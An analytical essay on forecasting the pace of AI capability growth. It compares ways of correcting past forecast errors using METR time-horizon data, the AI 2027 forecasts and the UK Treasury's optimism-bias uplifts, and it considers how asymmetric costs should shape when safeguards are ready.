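According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, but an earlier METR paper had discussed what could slow progress or speed it up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of METR's seven-month doubling time, predicted that limits on computing power would slow growth in the time horizon "somewhat", though extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial amount of AI research once the time horizon reached tens of hours, and that progress would then speed up.

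To turn METR's estimate into a forecast, Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution from other causes. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure they use. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. They then estimated when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI:

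| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

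All of the forecasters now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the same company's data, including staff surveys that METR considers hard to interpret. The earliest date also comes from runs that the model had assigned a very low probability. The straight-line method has the advantage of assuming no further acceleration from automation, and it still gives 2027, but only if the past year's pace continues.

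Some people expect the pace to keep rising. Rodriguez describes how the time Anthropic needs for two years' worth of progress could shrink from a year to six months, then to three months and eventually to six weeks. For this to happen, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down, and faster researchers can't be left waiting for experiments to finish. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, they would be left waiting and the acceleration would stop. METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic but warned that it might be missing important bottlenecks.

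### Evidence from real work

Naam argues that all of these forecasts rely on the wrong kind of task. He estimates time horizons of 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The time horizons inferred from AI systems' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, well beyond the tenfold difference that METR had allowed for. The time horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long by Naam's measure.

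A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI improved equally fast on real work and on benchmarks, doubling every four months, its performance on real work would lag by only 20 months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more than its size. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than in the extrapolations. If that continues, AI could keep setting records on benchmarks without speeding up research nearly as much as Lifland and colleagues expect.

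Five months at one company is a short record, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The mix of tasks may also have changed. As AI systems get better, people tend to give them harder work, so the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while the systems improve. METR avoids this by giving every system the same tasks, but most of those tasks have answers that software can check.

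METR's estimate and Naam's could both be roughly right, because METR claimed a doubled pace only for well-specified tasks. However, Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, while the evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures on real work. Benchmarks can also miss progress. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in AI's mathematics scores, even as AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

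## How each method performs if progress slows, continues or speeds up

Nobody knows whether AI will keep improving at its recent pace, but we can calculate how wrong each correction would be if it doesn't. The forecaster who expected 1.71 doublings of the time horizon a year, when the actual pace was 3.00, again expects 1.71 a year for the next two years. The best system now has a time horizon of 12 hours, and she most wants to know when a system will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The slow pace of 1.5 doublings a year and the fast pace of 4 are invented, and the numbers below are calculations rather than forecasts.

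| | Doublings a year | Growth over two years | Time horizon after two years | Time until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the offset | 1.71 | 10.8-fold | 129 hours | 2.2 years |
| Forecast with the offset | 3.00 | 64-fold | 768 hours | 1.3 years |
| Outcome if progress slows | 1.50 | 8-fold | 96 hours | 2.5 years |
| Outcome if progress continues | 3.00 | 64-fold | 768 hours | 1.3 years |
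| Outcome if progress speeds up | 4.00 | 256-fold | 3,072 hours | 0.9 years |

If the pace holds, the forecast corrected with the offset is exactly right, while the uncorrected forecast is too low by a factor of 6 and puts the arrival of the 167-hour system 11 months too late. If progress speeds up, both forecasts are too low, the uncorrected one by a factor of 24 and the corrected one by a factor of 4.

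If progress slows, the offset makes a good forecast worse. Her forecast goes from 1.3 times too high to eight times too high, and from four months too early to 15 months too early.

The starting point is harder to measure than the pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a shared error in the human timings could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true starting point is about 5.2 hours instead of 12, the threshold is 1.2 doublings further away, which adds about five months at three doublings a year and ten months at 1.5. These estimates assume every doubling is equally hard, which Fithian's results roughly support for tasks longer than half an hour.

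### The break-even pace

The offset beats no correction when the actual pace, *r*, is closer to 3.00 than to 1.71. The two forecasts are equally wrong halfway between:

(1.71 + 3.00) ÷ 2 = 2.36 doublings a year

That is one doubling every 5.1 months. If AI improves faster than this, the forecaster should have subtracted her past error, and if it improves more slowly, she should have left her forecast alone. Losing half of the acceleration is enough for the offset to make her forecast worse, even if progress stays faster than its old rate.

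If a forecaster has changed her forecast since the last round, her break-even pace is the new forecast plus 0.64 doublings a year, which is half the old shortfall. If she now expects one doubling every 4.2 months, as Todd did, the offset helps only if the horizon doubles faster than once every 3.4 months.

The break-even pace also depends on how she measures error. It is one doubling every 5.1 months if she measures the time horizon in doublings. If she measures error in the date on which a system crosses a threshold, it is the average of the two doubling times, (7 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5.5 months. If she measures error in the number of hours after two years, it is 4.6 months, the doubling time that leads to the midpoint between 129 and 768 hours. At one doubling every five months, the offset would therefore improve her forecast of the date but worsen her forecast in hours.

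### Correcting by part of the past error

She has to choose before she knows the pace, so she needs probabilities. If she wants the smallest expected squared error, her best forecast is the average of the possible paces, weighted by their probabilities. The share of the past error to subtract is then

share = (expected pace − 1.71) ÷ 1.29

With a 30% chance of a slowdown to 1.5 and a 70% chance that nothing changes, the expected pace is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.55. The share is 0.84 ÷ 1.29, or 65%. If she gives 30% to the slow pace, 50% to the current one and 20% to the fast one, the expected pace rises to 2.75 and the share to about 81%. These are her typical misses in doublings a year:

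| Correction | 30% slow, 70% unchanged | 30% slow, 50% unchanged, 20% fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| Full offset | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Best share | 0.69 (subtracting 65%) | 0.90 (subtracting 81%) |

Most of the improvement comes from making a correction at all. Fine-tuning the share of past error to subtract helps somewhat in the first case and very little in the second, but it does limit the worst outcome. If she subtracts 65% and progress slows, her two-year forecast is about four times too high instead of eight, but if the pace holds, it is too low by a factor of nearly two.

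Subtracting the whole past error is still better than making no correction as long as the expected pace is above 2.36 doublings a year. If progress can only slow or continue at its current pace, the chance of a slowdown must be under 43% for that to hold. A chance of faster progress justifies a larger correction, and there is some reason to allow for it. METR's report on Anthropic, as quoted in The Indian Express, found "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". But that chance would have to be large to offset the risk of a slowdown. With a 30% chance of 1.5 doublings a year, subtracting the whole error would become best only once the chance of 4 doublings reached 45%.

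Squared error penalises big misses heavily. If she counts a miss of two doublings as only twice as bad as a miss of one, her best forecast is the median pace. The median is 3.00 in both examples, so she should subtract all of the past error.

Shrinkage reduces the offset because the past error may have been partly luck, and the chance of a slowdown is a separate reason to reduce it further. In the earlier example, where four past forecasts shared one surprise, shrinkage kept 62% of the offset, for an expected pace of 2.51 without a slowdown. Adding the 30% chance of a slowdown lowers the expected pace to 2.21 and the share kept to 38%. These figures rest on invented inputs, so she should publish her own inputs with the forecast.

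### Repaired models with unchanged inputs

A repaired model's forecast can be as wrong as the offset's if the forecaster uses the wrong inputs. The invented formula for reasoning training started from 1.71 doublings a year and added 0.8 for each tenfold increase in reasoning training and 0.5 for each tenfold increase in computation per answer. If she assumes that both will keep growing tenfold a year, she gets 3.01 doublings a year, or 65-fold growth over two years, compared with 64-fold from the offset. If the pace instead falls to 1.5 doublings a year, both forecasts are about eight times too high.

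The formula gives exactly the slow pace of 1.5 doublings a year if reasoning training and computation per answer stop growing and effective compute grows eightfold a year instead of 10.7-fold. But the forecaster has to foresee all three changes. If she foresees only that reasoning training will stop growing, her forecast falls to 2.21 doublings a year and is still 2.7 times too high after two years.

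How much the forecaster gains from the repair depends on how soon she sees the inputs change. If the slowdown begins immediately and she learns about the inputs after six months, she can correct the remaining 18 months of her forecast. If she used an offset instead, she would have to wait until she next compared her forecasts with results. If she did that once a year and used only the latest error, she would also forecast 1.5 from then on, so the repair would have gained her six months. If the inputs are secret and researchers can estimate them only after a model comes out, the repair may gain her nothing.

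Faster progress is an equal problem for repair, because the model has to include the cause of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so a forecaster who had repaired her model only by tracking training compute would have missed the acceleration, even with perfect data.

### Noticing a change of pace

An offset can also adapt to a slowdown if recent errors count for more than old ones. Consider a forecaster who always predicts 1.71 doublings a year. The actual pace is 1.71 for two years, then 3.00 for two years, then 1.50. Here are her corrected forecasts for the following year under different ways of averaging her past errors:

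| Record so far | All errors count equally | Each error counts half as much as the next one | Only the latest error counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the second fast year | 2.36 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| After one slow year | 2.19 | 2.10 | 1.50 |
| After two slow years | 2.07 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

Weighting all past errors equally adjusts the forecast slowly, whether progress speeds up or slows down. After two fast years it adds only half of the correction she needs, and after two slow ones it still leaves her forecast well above 1.50. Using only the latest error adjusts fastest, but it carries each year's random variation into the next forecast. Halving the weight with each year further back is a reasonable compromise. Once the record is long, it passes on about as much random variation as a plain average of the last three errors.

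Castle and colleagues tested how quickly a forecaster can detect a change in trend. They simulated 10,000 series with 80 observations before the change and looked for errors too large to be chance. When the change in yearly growth was at least four times the usual scatter, they detected it from the first new observation more than 90% of the time. When it was twice the scatter, they needed two observations. Fitting a new trend when nothing had changed made the forecasts slightly worse, and the effect was larger after a single observation.

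Their results give a rough idea of how long it would take to detect a slowdown in AI. Suppose measured time horizons scatter around their trend by half a doubling. If progress slows from 3.00 to 1.50 doublings a year, the shortfall grows by 1.5 doublings a year and reaches two doublings, four times the scatter, after 16 months. The forecaster with the offset expected the 167-hour system after 15 months, so she would become confident of the slowdown only around the time that the system failed to appear. The true delay could be longer, because nobody has 80 observations of the time horizon at regular intervals.

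### Repairing first and subtracting the remainder

A forecaster can combine the two methods. She can repair the causes of error she understands, run the repaired model on past years, and subtract the remaining error from its forecast.

For example, she might add reasoning training to her model but not computation per answer. For the year when the pace was 3.00, her repaired model gives 1.71 + 0.80 = 2.51, an error of −0.49. If nothing changes, subtracting that error brings the next forecast to 3.00. Subtracting the old error of −1.29 instead would correct for reasoning training twice, giving 3.80 and making the two-year forecast three times too high.

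Combining the two methods is most useful when only the repaired cause changes. If developers stop expanding reasoning training, her model's forecast falls back to 1.71, and the remaining correction raises it to 2.20, close to the 2.21 given by the full formula. The offset alone would still give 3.00.

The test on past years has to use the inputs the forecaster would have predicted at the time, not the values researchers measured later. Otherwise, the test will leave out her mistakes about the inputs, and the remaining error will look too small.

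### Optimism bias in British public projects

The British government has combined the two methods for more than twenty years. Officials planning public projects tend to underestimate costs, so HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* tells them to add a percentage called an optimism-bias uplift. The percentages come from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past projects. The starting uplift for capital costs is 24% for ordinary buildings, 51% for unusual ones such as specialist hospitals, and 200% for equipment and software development. These figures are the average past overruns at an early stage of planning, so they are offsets in the sense used here, although the Treasury calls them upper bounds.

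Mott MacDonald also estimated how much of the average overrun came from each cause, and planners may reduce the uplift as they deal with these causes. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital has an estimated cost of £100 million, which the uplift raises to £151 million. These are the causes that the planners address:

| Cause of overruns | Share of the uplift | How far the planners have dealt with it | Reduction in the uplift |
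|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractors | 5% | Fully | 5% |
| Complex design | 3% | Fully | 3% |
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 40% | 9.2% |
| Poor information about the project | 6% | Fully | 6% |
| Problems with the site | 1% | Fully | 1% |

The reductions add up to about 24%, so the uplift falls from 51% to 39%. The forecast cost becomes £139 million, plus £0.89 million for managing the risks.

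Planners start with the full uplift and must justify every reduction with tangible evidence, which someone independent should verify. An AI forecaster could likewise start by subtracting the whole past error, and reduce that offset only after someone else had confirmed that her repaired model removed part of the error in past years.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) has a simpler case. A £100 million engineering project starts with an uplift of 66%, or £66 million. The planners identify a risk that would add £30 million to the cost, then spend £10 million to prevent it. The uplift falls to £36 million, so the total, including the £10 million spent on prevention, drops from £166 million to £146 million.

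That reduction may be too large. If the risk had only a 50% chance of occurring, it would have added £15 million to the cost on average, but the planners subtract £30 million. They also assume that the same sort of risk contributed to the past overruns that the 66% is based on. If the risk was specific to this project, preventing it gives them no reason to expect fewer of the usual problems. A forecaster can make the same mistake with AI if she shrinks the offset after repairing a cause that had little to do with her past errors.

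A London School of Economics blog post argues against any large reductions in the uplift. It reports final costs far above even the upper bounds and recommends higher uplifts, with a substantial minimum whatever planners have done to manage the risks. It also recommends keeping the highest and lowest uplifts only ten percentage points apart, which would leave officials less room to choose a convenient number. The Treasury's range for an unusual building is much wider, from 4% to 51%.

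Evidence from railways is more favorable to the system. Research for Britain's Department for Transport found that, with the uplifts and contingencies then in use, costs exceeded estimates by only 7% on average. The department still planned to update its uplifts using the new data. Both findings could be right, because an uplift that is accurate on average will be far too small for some projects.

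The department also warns against reading a 20% optimism bias as a 20% underestimate, because the comparison leaves out the contingency that planners had already added. If a £100 million estimate came with £13 million of contingency and the project cost £120 million, the £113 million budget was only about 6% too low. Adding 20% to that budget would correct for much of the same shortfall twice.

### How the writers of AI 2027 combined the methods

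*AI 2027* started with an offset, slowing its scenario to 65% of its original pace, and then used a model to allow for slower growth in training compute and staff. The record of 2025 couldn't reflect that slower growth, which was expected to come later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's formal model had its own rate of progress, so adding its delays to the 65% pace could have counted some of the slowness twice. To avoid this, they first adjusted the model so that, without a slowdown in compute and staff, it reproduced the dates they had calculated from the 65% pace. They then added the slowdown and changed nothing else, so they could attribute all of the resulting delay to slower growth in compute and staff. They also noted that the model left out AI's help with designing hardware, which would shorten the move from automated coding to superintelligence.

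In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave more weight to its model and less to the offset. Progress now seemed to be 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Kokotajlo calculated that automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. But three other estimates of the date, based on the time horizon, the speed-up of programmers and company revenue, gave similar answers, so he moved his model's forecast by only one month to account for the observed pace.

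Lifland adjusted his forecasts for errors he hadn't identified in the team's models. The previous model had predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he had set his own median at 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate. In August he again set his forecast later than the new model's, but by less, because the team had tested this model more thoroughly. He chose the size of the correction by judgement rather than from a record of errors.

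His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He wanted to allow a greater chance that automated coding would take much longer, which an offset that only moved the date couldn't have done.

By November all three had moved their forecasts earlier. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimates imply that the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If that's right, slowing the whole scenario to 65% or 75% of its pace moved the forecast for this speed-up later when it should have moved earlier. A single offset for a scenario has the same weakness as one for a mixed set of benchmarks, because the parts of either can have opposite errors.

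### When a late warning costs more

For dangerous capabilities, a forecast that is too low is probably worse than one that is too high, although the two have counted as equally bad so far. A company that finishes its safeguards too early pays for staff and equipment it doesn't need yet, whereas finishing them too late may allow people to use the system to do serious harm.

Return to the 167-hour threshold, with a 20% chance that a system reaches it after 11 months, a 50% chance after 15 months and a 30% chance after 30. Let each month of being early cost 1 unit. The table gives the expected cost of having safeguards ready by each date:

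| Safeguards ready after | If a month late also costs 1 | If a month late costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months (fast pace) | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 15 months (full offset) | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| 27 months (no correction) | 9.9 | 44.8 |
| 30 months (slow pace) | 11.4 | 57.0 |

If being a month late costs the company as much as being a month early, it should prepare for the date that the full offset gives. If being late costs more than four times as much, it should prepare for the fast pace of 4 doublings a year. That pace exceeds the original forecast of 1.71 doublings a year by 178% of the past error.

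The correction jumps sharply because there are only three scenarios. With a smooth spread of possible paces, it grows gradually. If the spread is a bell curve with an average of 2.75 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.90, and underestimating is five times as bad as overestimating by the same number of doublings, it is best to plan for the 83rd percentile. That is 3.62 doublings a year, which means a correction of 148% of the past error. If she were less certain about the pace, the best correction would be larger.

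False alarms also waste money and damage credibility. A company preparing for the fast pace will be ready too early in 80% of cases, by four months if the current pace continues and by 19 months if it slows. Managers who have paid for 19 months of unused safeguards may ignore the next warning, even if it is right. The cost of being early should include this loss of trust. If that doubles the cost, the company should plan for the fast pace only if being late is at least eight times as expensive as being early would be without the loss of trust. Under the Treasury's guidance, officials should withhold approval or attach conditions when the uplift remains high, so an overly cautious uplift could similarly stop a good public project.

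Even someone who thinks being late is very harmful has good reasons to keep the extra margin out of the forecast itself. Other people use the same forecast, and its errors affect them differently. An investor building data centres for this kind of AI may lose more from being early than from being late. If each month early costs the investor more than 2.3 times as much as each month late, he should plan for 30 months, and a forecast that already includes the safety team's margin would mislead him. The safety team may also add its own margin without knowing that the forecaster has already added one.

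Padding also makes the record of errors useless. Suppose a cautious forecaster reports 4 doublings a year when she really expects 2.75, and the pace turns out to be 3. Her recorded error is +1, but the error in her real expectation was −0.25. Anyone who subtracts the recorded error next year will lower her forecast when it should have been raised.

So she should publish her honest probabilities, and the people making the decision should add the margin that fits their costs. The switching value, which appears in the Treasury's 2026 examples, can help with this. It is the value at which a decision would change. For instance, a project with an expected initial cost of £2 million remains worthwhile until that cost reaches about £2.58 million.

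The same calculation works for safeguards. Suppose they take nine months to build, and the company is considering whether to start now or wait a year for more evidence. If it waits, the safeguards will be ready after 21 months. A system will reach 167 hours before then if the pace is above 2.17 doublings a year, so the switching value is 2.17. The company doesn't need to know whether the pace will be 3 or 4, because waiting would be a mistake in either case. The forecaster's probabilities imply a 70% chance that the pace will exceed 2.17. If starting now would prevent the harm, the company should do so whenever the harm would cost more than about 1.4 times as much as starting a year early.

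In his response to METR's report, Zvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's forecast. He still argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.
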